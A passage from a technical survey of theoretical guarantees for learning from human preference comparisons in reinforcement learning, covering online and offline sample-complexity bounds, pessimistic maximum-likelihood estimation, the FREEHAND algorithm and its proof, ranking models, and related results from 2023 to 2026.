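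The reduction applies when the learner knows the link function and the base algorithm tolerates reward errors of size $\varepsilon_0$. The base algorithm must also be able to use the rewards that comparisons provide. When the judge compares only whole trajectories, the algorithm gets one number per episode, unless the reward class lets the learner divide that number among the steps. Labels for a repeated question must be independent, which is plausible for a crowd of annotators but not for one person who remembers the last answer. As Wu and Sun note, the result is a sample-complexity guarantee, not a regret bound, and its running time is that of the base algorithm.

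The reduction and Chen and colleagues' lower bound together suggest that comparisons are about as informative as one noisy reward per episode, as long as κ is moderate. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this by taking an algorithm that learns from one reward per episode, changing the loss function that fits the reward, and obtaining the same sample-complexity guarantee for preferences.

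In the table, T is the number of rounds, each with two trajectories. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors, except for the log T in the first row. Yue and colleagues, Yue and Joachims, and Chen and colleagues measure regret in win probability, while the others measure it in reward.

| Class | Work and setting | Upper bound | Lower bound | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Yue and colleagues: K arms, H = 1, margin ε | $(K/\varepsilon)\log T$ | Same order | Yes |
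| Tabular | Novoseller and colleagues: linear link, reward range at most 1/2 | $S\sqrt{AHT}$, Bayesian and asymptotic | None given | Yes |
| Tabular | Xu and colleagues: values at most 1, better policies win duels | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ labels for gap ε | $SA/\varepsilon^2$ labels | Yes |
| Linear | Pacchiano and colleagues: known transitions | $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ | $d\sqrt{T}$ | No |
| Linear | Pacchiano and colleagues: unknown tabular transitions | $\kappa d\sqrt{T} + H^2\sqrt{dSAT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{dAT}$ | $d\sqrt{T}$ | No |
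| Linear | Chen and colleagues (2022): linear preference probabilities | $\tilde d_{\mathbb P}\sqrt{HT} + \tilde d_{\mathbb T}\sqrt{T}$ | $(\tilde d_{\mathbb P} + \tilde d_{\mathbb T})\sqrt{T}$ | No |
| Linear | Wu and Sun: linear transitions and rewards | Sublinear regret, polynomial in κ | None given | Yes |
| General | Yue and Joachims: concave utility, H = 1 | $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$ | None given | Yes |
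| General | Chen and colleagues (2022): bounded eluder dimension | $\sqrt{d_{\mathbb P}HT\log\mathcal N_{\mathbb P}} + \sqrt{d_{\mathbb T}T\log\mathcal N_{\mathbb T}}$ | Linear case only | No |
| General | Wang and colleagues: reward error $\varepsilon_0$ tolerated | Episodes of the base algorithm, plus $d_R^2\kappa^2/\varepsilon_0^2$ labels | None given | If the base algorithm is |

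## The first offline bounds: linear rewards, 2023

An offline learner has a fixed set of comparisons and cannot query the pairs it is least sure of, as an online learner can. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) gave the first bounds for this setting, mainly for contextual bandits, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a linear reward $r(s,a) = \langle\phi(s,a),\theta^*\rangle$. In a language model, φ could be the output of the network without its last layer. The features have length at most L and θ\* has length at most B, so the rewards of any two answers differ by at most R = 2LB.

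### What the maximum likelihood estimate gets right

Let $x_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison i. The matrix $\Sigma = \frac1N\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, the data covariance, records which directions the N comparisons cover. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the MLE $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; f, \qquad f = C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

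where C is an unspecified constant. (If Σ is singular, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it and a small term to the bound.)

The proof uses the curvature of the average log-loss and its gradient at θ\*. The curvature is at least Σ/κ, because the slope of the sigmoid is at least 1/κ on the allowed range. The gradient at θ\* is an average of N independent errors with mean zero, so it is small, of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/N}$ in the matching norm. Since the loss curves upwards this strongly and is almost flat at θ\*, its minimum must be nearby, and dividing the gradient by the curvature gives the bound. The gradient step uses only the fact that each error is at most 1, so this is another bound in which the required number of labels grows as κ² when growth as κ would be enough.

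The guarantee holds only in the norm set by the data, because

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}^2 = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \langle\hat\theta-\theta^*, x_i\rangle^2$$

is the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences over the pairs in the dataset. If a direction appears in only one of the N comparisons, an error of size e there adds just e²/N to the mean. The bound allows a mean of order κ²d/N, so e can be as large as κ√d, however large N is. A direction that never appears adds nothing at all. The estimate is therefore accurate for typical pairs in the data, but the answer with the highest estimated reward need not be typical.

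### Why the greedy policy can fail

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three arms whose rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times and arm 1 with arm 3 once. Arm 3 wins its only comparison with probability σ(−1), about 0.27. When it does, the MLE gives arm 3 the highest reward that the class allows, so the greedy policy picks it and earns 0 instead of 1. The expected loss in reward is therefore about 0.27, and a million more comparisons between arms 1 and 2 would not reduce it.

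The 2023 paper proves the general point with four actions and θ\* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $\hat\theta_1+\hat\theta_2$ |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | $\hat\theta_1$ |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | $\hat\theta_2$ |

The dataset compares actions 1 and 2 N − 1 times, and actions 2 and 3 once. Action 2 wins that one comparison with probability 0.27, in which case $\hat\theta_1$ is positive. Action 1 then has a higher estimated reward than action 4, and action 2 a higher one than action 3, whatever $\hat\theta_2$ is. So the greedy policy picks action 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. Zhu and colleagues state the result as an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every N > 1. Their proof also requires the other comparisons to come out close to even, which weakens the bound by a factor of two and, strictly,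 needs N > 500. The argument above omits that step and gives an expected loss of about 0.27 for large N.

The best action, number 4, never appears in this dataset, but the data still determine its reward well because its features are the difference between those of actions 1 and 2. The greedy policy fails because the data determine the reward of a bad action poorly. In simulations of this example, with N from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions for each value of N, the error measured in the data norm shrank as N grew, but the loss of the greedy policy did not.

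The "for every N" claim relies on a dataset that changes with N, in which the rare pair gets one comparison however many there are in total. If the pairs instead come from a fixed distribution that connects all the arms, the MLE converges to the true rewards and the greedy loss vanishes as N grows. Zhu and colleagues (2024) also consider random datasets in which each comparison involves the rare pair with probability 1/N. Exactly one such comparison occurs about 37% of the time, and its label is misleading 27% of the time, so the greedy policy fails in about 10% of datasets. In practice, the concern is long-tailed data, where even a very large dataset contains some kinds of answer that annotators judged only once or twice.

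### The pessimistic MLE

Pessimism is the remedy here too. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the MLE $\hat\theta$ over vectors of length at most B.
2. Form the ellipsoid of all θ with $\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma}\le f$. It contains θ\* with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Choose a reference vector v, and compute the lowest value of each policy over the ellipsoid, relative to v. If $\phi(\pi)$ is the average feature vector of the answers that π gives, this value is
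$$\hat J(\pi) = \langle\phi(\pi)-v,\hat\theta\rangle - f\,\|\phi(\pi)-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$
4. Return the policy with the highest $\hat J(\pi)$.

In the three-arm example, take v to be the features of arm 1, and set C = 1, δ = 0.1 and R = 2, so that κ is about 9.5. Suppose arm 3 won its only comparison. Its estimated advantage over arm 1 is 2, the largest allowed, but its margin is about 22, so its score is about −20. Arm 2 has an estimated disadvantage of about 1 and a margin of 0.7, so its score is about −1.7. Arm 1 has the highest score, 0. The margin of arm 3 stays at about 22 for every N, because f shrinks as 1/√N while the norm it multiplies grows as √N.

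The suboptimality gap of the resulting policy is at most

$$2C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\;\cdot\;\|\phi(\pi^*)-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The proof uses the same chain of three inequalities as the proof for the two-armed bandit with numerical rewards, and it works for any comparator policy in place of π\*. In the four-action example, the pessimistic policy's gap shrinks as 1/√N, and the simulations showed the same rate.

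The last factor, the coverage term, depends only on the comparator, so this is a single-policy guarantee. Keeping this term small is also a weaker requirement than bounding a ratio of frequencies, because the comparisons only need to cover the direction $\phi(\pi^*)-v$. Action 4 had no comparisons, yet its coverage term is close to 1. For plain arms without features, indirect comparisons also provide information. A hundred comparisons of A with B and a hundred of B with C give as much information about A against C as fifty direct comparisons would.

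The reference vector is necessary because preferences reveal only differences in reward. If two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), their difference is (0, 1), so no amount of data can determine the weight on the first feature. The coverage term is then infinite with v = 0 but at most 1 with v = (1, 0). A bad choice of v can make the pessimistic learner worse than the greedy one. If v is the feature vector of arm 3 in the three-arm example, arm 3 scores 0 and the other two arms get large penalties for being hard to compare with it. The pessimistic learner then always picks arm 3 and loses 1, while the greedy learner loses 0.27. The theorem still holds because the coverage term is about √N in this case. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data, which is arm 1's here.

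They also prove a matching lower bound. For d > 6, any coverage limit Λ ≥ 2 and N at least of order dΛ², every algorithm has a gap of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/N}$ on some problem whose coverage term is at most Λ. The proof uses d/3 prompts with three answers each. One answer appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons for its prompt, and it is either slightly better or slightly worse than a well-studied alternative. The learner has only about N/(dΛ²) labels per prompt for this answer, so it can't detect differences smaller than about $\Lambda\sqrt{d/N}$.

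The two bounds depend on d, N and Λ in the same way, but the lower bound contains no κ because all the rewards in its construction are close to zero. In the upper bound, κ grows exponentially with R = 2LB. The published lemma has LB in place of 2LB, but its proof uses 2LB. With d = 10, a coverage term of 1 and a target gap of 0.1, the upper bound requires about 26,000 labels when R = 1 and about 23 million when R = 5, ignoring constants and the δ term. The paper doesn't show whether the problem at R = 5 is really that hard or the proof is loose.

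The method also requires a finite bound on rewards. Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran the pessimistic MLE on bandits with 10 and 20 arms, using 60 comparisons and no limit on the rewards, and it performed badly. They suspect the missing limit was the cause, which makes sense because an arm that wins its only comparison has an infinite estimated reward, and no finite margin can offset that. The experiment used a single random seed, so it is weak evidence. Their alternative, iterative data smoothing, moves each label a little towards the model's prediction after every pass through the data. Labels for rare pairs drift to 50%, so the rewards of rarely seen arms stay near their starting values. In language-model experiments, the true reward kept rising under this method, whereas with the ordinary MLE it began to fall after a few thousand steps. They do not prove a bound on the gap for iterative data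 smoothing.

Computing the ellipsoid is impractical with neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for deviating from the original model has a similar effect. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gave conditions under which no caution beyond this penalty is necessary.

### Comparisons of whole trajectories

The same method works for longer horizons if the judge compares two trajectories that start in the same state. The features of a trajectory are the sum of its per-step features, and $\phi(\pi)$ is the expected sum under π. The learner must know the transition probabilities to compute $\phi(\pi)$, as in the simpler version of Pacchiano and colleagues' online algorithm. The bound then has the same form as before.

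Linear rewards can remove the exponential factor that comes from coverage. In the earlier process with H left-or-right choices, evenly mixed data and a comparator that always goes left, a bound based on $C_{tr} = 2^H$ would contain a factor of $2^{H/2}$, which is 32 for H = 10 and 1,024 for H = 20. If going left at step h earns an unknown reward $\theta_h$ and going right earns nothing, the reward is linear with d = H, and the data covariance is half the identity matrix on average. With v equal to the average features in the data, the coverage term is $\sqrt{H/2}$, which is 2.2 for H = 10 and 3.2 for H = 20. The term is smaller because each comparison provides information about every step at which the two trajectories differ, and the linear model combines this information across trajectories even if none of them goes left at every step.

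Assuming linear rewards doesn't help when the data contain only the trajectories left-right and right-left. Every comparison is then between going left first and going left second, so none shows what going left twice is worth compared with going left once. The coverage term is infinite, just like $C_{tr}$.

The factor κ worsens with the horizon because the reward range is now 2HLB. The printed lemma omits the growing exponential that appears in its proof, so its bound looks almost independent of the reward range.

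Zhu and colleagues also consider judges who compare two actions in the same state, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. The MLE then estimates the long-run value of each action under the optimal policy. If the data cover all directions well, the greedy policy is good. Pessimism is harder because it needs a lower bound on the value of every candidate policy, and these labels give information only about the optimal one. The paper leaves the pessimistic case open.

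### Rankings of several answers

Annotators for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe this theory set out to explain, ranked several answers to each prompt. The usual model for rankings is the Plackett–Luce model. The judge first picks the best of the K answers, each with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the best of the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The probability of the ranking $a_1 \succ a_2 \succ \dots \succ a_K$ is therefore

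$$\prod_{j=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(s,a_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K}e^{r(s,a_k)}}.$$

For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model.

One can fit the reward to the full likelihood or, as OpenAI did, split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons. Splitting is legitimate because, under Plackett–Luce, one answer ranks above another with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, whatever else is in the list. However, it ignores the dependence between pairs from the same ranking.

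Zhu and colleagues prove that both the full MLE and the splitting estimator converge in the data norm and give good policies when combined with pessimism. Their bound for the full MLE has a factor of K² and a worse exponential dependence on the reward range, while their bound for splitting has no factor of K. They attribute this gap to a loose analysis rather than to an advantage of splitting. As the number of rankings grows, the full MLE has the smaller variance. In simulations with random three-dimensional features, K = 4 and K = 9, and 10 to 500 rankings, the full MLE had the smaller error, especially for K = 9.

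When all K answers are equally good, picking the best of m answers gives as much information as 2(1 − 1/m) independent comparisons. A full ranking is a series of such choices, so its information is the sum of these values over m = K, K − 1, …, 2.

| K | Pairs in one ranking | Worth in independent comparisons, full MLE | Worth after splitting into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
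| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting therefore requires about 6% more rankings for K = 4 and 14% more for K = 9, a modest increase for a simpler method. The calculation also shows why it helps to ask for the whole ranking, since a judge who names only the winner provides less than two comparisons' worth of information, however long the list. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) had found the same pattern in online learning, where larger sets improve the order of the sample complexity only when the learner receives rankings rather than just winners.

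Neither offline bound improves as K grows. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) proved a bound that does, for a learner that chooses which answers to have ranked. After T rankings of K answers, the gap is of order $d/\sqrt{KT}$, with no exponential factor in the leading term. Their lower bound is $d/(K\sqrt{T})$, which is smaller by a factor of √K. The information in the table grows roughly in proportion to K, which fits the upper bound. Splitting each ranking into pairs worked better in their experiments, unlike in the 2023 simulations. Their method updates the estimate with one quick step per observation and never computes the exact MLE, so the result about the MLE's variance doesn't apply to it.

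Zhu and colleagues also apply the ranking model to inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner sees only what an expert did. They treat the expert's trajectory as the winner among all possible ones. Their error bound is proportional to the number of possible trajectories, which usually grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Later refinements

The factor d is a problem for language models, whose feature vectors have thousands of entries. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that only k of the d entries of θ\* are nonzero. The best possible squared estimation error then falls from order d/N to order (k/N) log(d/k). For d = 4,096 and k = 20, reaching the same error takes about 40 times fewer labels, ignoring constants. An estimator with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes small entries to zero, nearly achieves this rate if the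 data covariance is well behaved. These results bound the error of the reward estimate, so a policy guarantee would still need a coverage term. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead uses the ellipsoid and the worst-case reward to justify a practical fine-tuning method.

Two papers from early 2026 study a different source of error, which is that fine-tuning uses a finite set of prompts. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) bound the gap between a policy's performance on the $n$ prompts used to tune it and its performance on new ones. They assume linear rewards and a KL-regularised objective, and let the learner see the true rewards. Their main assumption is that the features seen in training cover nearly all of every new feature vector, with a remainder of order at most $1/n$. The gap is then of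 order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the proof shows that replacing one prompt hardly changes the policy's performance.

This bound, which Li and colleagues describe as dimension-free, still depends on dimension through the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature covariance. If the prompts cover r directions, that eigenvalue is at most of order 1/r, so the bound is at least of order $\sqrt{r/n}$. In effect, r replaces d, which is a gain when the features lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. The results for gradient methods are much weaker. The theorem guarantees the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate for stochastic gradient ascent only after n⁴ steps, or a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts.

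Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use a learned reward and don't assume that it is linear. They bound the difference between a policy's measured score in training and its true KL-regularised value by the sum of three errors. One comes from sampling finitely many prompts and answers. Generating more answers per prompt can't make up for having too few prompts. Another comes from clipping extreme values in the KL penalty, a common way to stabilise training, and doesn't vanish with more data. The third comes from the reward model and is at most

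$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\text{mean squared reward error on the training distribution}},$$

where the χ² divergence measures how far the policy's answers are from those used to train the reward model.

Like the linear bound, this one multiplies accuracy on the data by a coverage term, but here the term depends on the learned policy, so its value is unknown in advance. In the three-arm example, the greedy policy that chooses arm 3 has a coverage factor of about 45, because arm 3 fills only one of the 2,002 places in the dataset. The bound correctly guarantees nothing about that policy, but it doesn't help the learner avoid it. The formula also measures reward error against the true reward, whose absolute level can't be determined from preference labels.

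## Offline bounds for general reward classes, 2023 to 2026

The pessimistic MLE depends on linear rewards, which make the set of plausible rewards an ellipsoid, but with neural networks that set has no simple shape. Zhan and colleagues proved the first single-policy guarantee for general classes of bounded reward functions. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, also covers rewards defined on the whole trajectory.

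### The FREEHAND algorithm

In each of the N labelled pairs, one trajectory comes from a distribution $\mu_0$ and the other, independently, from $\mu_1$. The learner is given a class $\mathcal G$ of candidate reward functions with values between 0 and $r_{\max}$. In the basic version, it is also given the transition probabilities.

1. Compute the MLE $\hat r$ over $\mathcal G$.
2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within ζ of that of $\hat r$. These functions form the confidence set $\mathcal R$.
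3. Choose a reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ over trajectories, and give each policy the score
$$\text{score}(\pi) = \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$
4. Return the policy with the highest score.

Step 3 subtracts the reference because preferences don't determine the absolute level of reward. Suppose three arms have true rewards 3, 2 and 2.5, and nearly all the comparisons are between arms 1 and 2. The class contains one other reward function, with rewards 1, 0 and 2.5. It fits the data about equally well, since arm 1 beats arm 2 by 1 under both functions. Without a reference, arm 1's worst value is 1 and arm 3's is 2.5, so the learner picks arm 3 and gets 0.5 less than the best reward. If the reference is an even mix of arms 1 and 2, arm 1 is 0.5 above it under both functions. Arm 3 equals the reference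 under the true rewards and is 2 above it under the other function, so its worst value is 0 and the learner picks arm 1.

The subtraction also ensures that the learned policy is at least as good as the reference whenever $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy that generates $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ scores 0, so the returned policy scores at least 0, and its true advantage over the reference is at least its score. This holds for any N and any κ. Zhan and colleagues recommend $\mu_0$ or $\mu_1$ as the reference so that the learner at least matches the recorded behaviour. Estimating the reference value from the recorded trajectories adds an error that shrinks as 1/√N.

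### The bound

Write $\Delta_r(\tau,\tau') = [r^*(\tau)-r^*(\tau')] - [r(\tau)-r(\tau')]$ for the error that a candidate r makes about the reward difference between two trajectories. FREEHAND's coverage coefficient is

$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi^\dagger,\,\tau'\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_0,\,\tau'\sim\mu_1}[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')^2]}}\right\}.$$

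The numerator is how much r undervalues the comparator relative to the reference, and the denominator is the typical error of r on pairs like those in the data. $C_r$ is large if some reward function fits the data well but badly undervalues the comparator.

If the class contains the true reward and ζ is a suitable multiple of $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c\,C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}},$$

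where c is a universal constant. The bracketing number $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class. A bracket is a pair of functions, one above the other, that differ by at most 1/N, and $\mathcal N$ is the number of brackets needed to enclose every preference model in the class. For a finite class it is at most the number of candidate rewards, so a million candidates contribute only log(10⁶), or about 14.

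For a class of a million reward functions with $C_r = 2$, δ = 0.1 and c = 1, reducing the gap to less than a tenth of the reward range takes about 170,000 labels if $r_{\max} = 1$ and 5.8 million if $r_{\max} = 5$.

With $\mu_{\text{ref}} = \mu_1$, $C_r$ is at most $\sqrt{C_{tr}}$, where $C_{tr}$ compares the comparator with $\mu_0$. How close $C_r$ comes to this limit depends on the reward class. In the earlier process with H left-or-right choices, if the class allows any reward for any trajectory, $C_r = \sqrt{(2^H-1)/2}$, or about 23 for H = 10 and 724 for H = 20. If the reward is a sum of per-step rewards, $C_r$ is at most $\sqrt{H/2}$, as for the pessimistic MLE.

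Zhan and colleagues also prove that a small $C_{sa}$ isn't enough in general, even for per-step rewards. But Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, obtain a bound in terms of $C_{sa}$ for such rewards under further assumptions about the data and the value functions.

### The proof

The first half of the proof shows that the confidence set $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward r\* with high probability. For a fixed candidate r, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed labels under r divided by their probability under r\*. Its expected value is 1, because the probabilities that r assigns to all possible labels add up to 1. By Markov's inequality, the log-likelihood of r therefore exceeds that of r\* by more than log(1/δ) with probability at most δ. A union bound extends this to every function in a finite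 class, with $\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)$ in place of log(1/δ). For an infinite class, the same argument works with the upper function of each bracket. The probabilities that this function assigns to the two possible labels add up to at most 1 + 1/N, so over N labels the expected ratio is at most $(1+1/N)^N \le e$. The log-likelihood of r\* is therefore within ζ of the MLE's, so r\* belongs to $\mathcal R$.

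Every other function in $\mathcal R$ must also predict preferences well. A known result about maximum likelihood bounds the mean squared error of its preference probabilities by a multiple of $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/N$. Since the slope of the link function is at least 1/κ, an error of p in a probability means an error of at most κp in the reward difference. Hence

$$\mathbb E_{\mu_0,\mu_1}[\Delta_r^2] \;\le\; \frac{c\,\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}\qquad\text{for every } r\in\mathcal R.$$

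The second half uses pessimism. Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of π minus the true value of the reference, and let $r^\dagger$ be the reward in $\mathcal R$ that is least favourable to the comparator. Then

$$J(\pi^\dagger)-J(\hat\pi) = V(\pi^\dagger)-V(\hat\pi) \le V(\pi^\dagger)-\text{score}(\hat\pi) \le V(\pi^\dagger)-\text{score}(\pi^\dagger) = \mathbb E_{\pi^\dagger,\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta_{r^\dagger}].$$

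As in the proof for the two-armed bandit, scores never exceed true values and $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. By the definition of $C_r$, the last expression is at most $C_r$ times the root-mean-square error on the data, which the first half bounded. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, a pessimistic learner falls short of the policy it wants to match by at most the amount it underestimates that policy's value.

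For linear rewards, this recovers the bound of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao up to logarithmic factors. The proof also works if the denominator of $C_r$ is an average over the N recorded pairs, which makes it $\|\theta^*-\theta\|_\Sigma$. If v is the average feature vector under the reference distribution, the numerator is $\langle\phi(\pi^\dagger)-v,\,\theta^*-\theta\rangle$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the ratio is at most $\|\phi(\pi^\dagger)-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, the coverage term of the pessimistic MLE. The reference distribution therefore generalises the reference vector v, and $\log\mathcal N$ is of order d up to a logarithm.

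### Unknown transitions

When the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it fits them by maximum likelihood at each step and builds a confidence set for them too. The score becomes the minimum over both rewards and transitions, and the bound gains the term

$$H\,r_{\max}\,C_P\sqrt{\frac{c\log(H\mathcal N_P/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\mathcal N_P$ is the largest bracketing number of the transition classes. $C_P$ compares a transition model's average error along the comparator's path with its root-mean-square error on the data, at the worst step and for the worst model in the class.

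The factors H and $r_{\max}$ come from replacing the true transition probabilities with the estimated ones, one step at a time. Each of the H replacements changes the expected reward by at most $r_{\max}$ times the average error at that step. As a fraction of the reward range, the term grows in proportion to H, so the number of trajectories must grow as H².

The term contains no κ and doesn't involve labels, so unlabelled trajectories would also reduce it. It needs only per-step coverage, even when the reward depends on the whole trajectory. However, the learned policy now matches the reference policy only up to this term, since errors in the transition model can lower the reference policy's score.

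### Why the max-min step is hard

Step 4 would be ordinary planning if $\mathcal R$ contained only one reward function and it were a sum over time steps. With many functions, the least favourable one depends on the whole policy, so the best action at one time step depends on the actions at all the others. Dynamic programming therefore fails, as it did for the optimistic online algorithms. Even finding the least favourable reward for one policy is a constrained optimization problem, and it isn't convex for neural networks.

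Linear per-step rewards are an exception when the state space is small and the transitions are known. The pessimistic score is then an estimated value minus a norm. This score is concave in the policy's state-action frequencies, so convex optimisation can find the policy with the highest score. Pacchiano and colleagues' online algorithm has to maximise a norm instead, which is much harder.

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the transitions are unknown, FREEHAND has to solve three nested problems, over policies, rewards and transitions. Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version that replaces the constraint with a penalty for low likelihood and alternates gradient steps on the policy and the reward. But the right penalty weight can depend on the policy, and Kang and Oh note that leaving it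 out loses the guarantee. They prove a bound for their own algorithm, which uses a different penalty.

### Comparisons between single actions

The max-min step is unnecessary if judges compare two actions in the same state. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao had left open the question of single-policy coverage for this kind of feedback. Zhan and colleagues assume that judges prefer $a$ to $a'$ with probability $\sigma(Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,a'))$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards. They fit the advantage, which is $Q^*(s,a)$ minus the value of the best action, by maximum likelihood at each step. The learner then takes the action with the highest estimated advantage, without pessimism.

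What replaces pessimism is a soft-margin assumption, which limits how often the best action is only slightly better than another. For some $\alpha_0$ and m, for every action a and every α > 0, the optimal policy must visit states where a is worse than the best action by less than α with probability at most $(\alpha/\alpha_0)^m$. With N labels for each step and A actions, the gap is then at most of order

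$$r_{\max}\,H A\left(\frac{\kappa_A^2\,C_{\text{act}}\log(H\mathcal N/\delta)}{\alpha_0^2\,N}\right)^{m/(m+2)},$$

where $\mathcal N$ now measures the advantage classes and $\kappa_A$ is the value of κ for the range of advantages. (The printed theorem omits $r_{\max}$, which appears in its proof.) If every wrong action is worse by at least $\alpha_0$, m is infinite and the gap shrinks as 1/N. For m = 2 the rate is 1/√N, and for m = 1 it is only $N^{-1/3}$.

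The proof needs a margin because the data cover only the states that the optimal policy visits. A single slightly suboptimal action can take the learner to a state outside the data, so the proof bounds the loss from each mistake by $r_{\max}$ and uses the margin to limit the number of mistakes. The best action must also be unique, although the assumption as stated allows ties, because choosing a different tied action can also take the learner outside the data.

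The coefficient $C_{\text{act}}$ is finite if the data cover the optimal policy's states and actions, and if the other action in each pair ranges over all the alternatives. The dataset's builder can meet the second condition by choosing that other action at random.

This feedback helps because most of the trajectory's reward cancels out of each comparison. Suppose a task has 20 steps worth up to 1 each, but one wrong action never reduces the total by more than 3 if the rest of the behaviour is optimal. The total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 20, so κ ≈ 485 million, whereas $\kappa_A$ is about 22. The bound still includes the total reward as a factor, but no longer depends on it exponentially. The drawback is that judges have to know how the task would go under optimal behaviour. This is a demanding requirement, since the learner's purpose is to find that behaviour.

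### Learning from a person's own choices

Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use n recordings of one person acting in the environment instead of comparisons. They assume a dynamic discrete choice model from econometrics, in which the person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a))$. Q is the value of the action to that person, given how they will actually behave later, including their mistakes. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 describes how far ahead the person looks. With two actions, the choice probability is the sigmoid of the difference in Q, as in an action comparison, but the person does not need to know optimal behaviour.

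Their algorithm, DCPPO, has three stages:

1. Estimate Q from the choices by maximum likelihood.
2. Recover the reward by regressing $\hat Q(s,a)-\gamma\hat V(s')$ on the features of (s, a), where $\hat V(s')$ is the estimated value to the person of the next state.
3. Plan backwards from the last step, subtracting a penalty from the value of each action that grows as the data become sparser in its direction.

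The third stage is easier to compute than FREEHAND's max-min because it applies pessimism to each step separately. If both transitions and rewards are linear in d known features, each step is worth at most 1 and the data cover the optimal policy, the gap is at most of order

$$(1+\gamma)\,A\,d^{3/2}H^2e^H/\sqrt n$$

up to logarithms. According to Li and colleagues, this is worse than the usual bound with observed rewards by a factor of about $Ae^H$. For ten steps, $e^H$ is 22,000, which raises the required number of trajectories by a factor of 485 million. The exponential has the same source as κ, the conversion of probabilities back into values. Whether a better method could avoid it was left as an open question. The method also extends to kernel classes, which can have infinitely many features, and keeps the 1/√n rate if the kernel's eigenvalues decay exponentially and coverage is good.

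Choices reveal only differences between actions in the same state, so DCPPO assumes that one known action has Q = 0 in every state. When γ = 1, this assumption doesn't affect which policy is best, because it changes the reward only by potential shaping. It is restrictive when γ < 1. For example, someone with γ = 0 considers only immediate reward, so their choices never show which states are better to be in, which a learner needs to know to maximise total reward.

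### Bounds on the parameters

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in the d parameters of a smooth nonlinear reward, rather than measuring the size of the reward class. An earlier bound of this kind by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao included a term for the reward's curvature that didn't shrink with more data. The new proof uses the fact that label errors average out to show that most of this term also shrinks as 1/√N.

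Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the reward difference in pair i with respect to the parameters, evaluated at the true parameters, and let α be the smallest eigenvalue of $\frac1N\sum_i g_ig_i^\top$. For large N, the gap of the greedy policy is at most of order

$$\frac{b\,\kappa}{\sqrt\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where b bounds the length of the reward's gradient.

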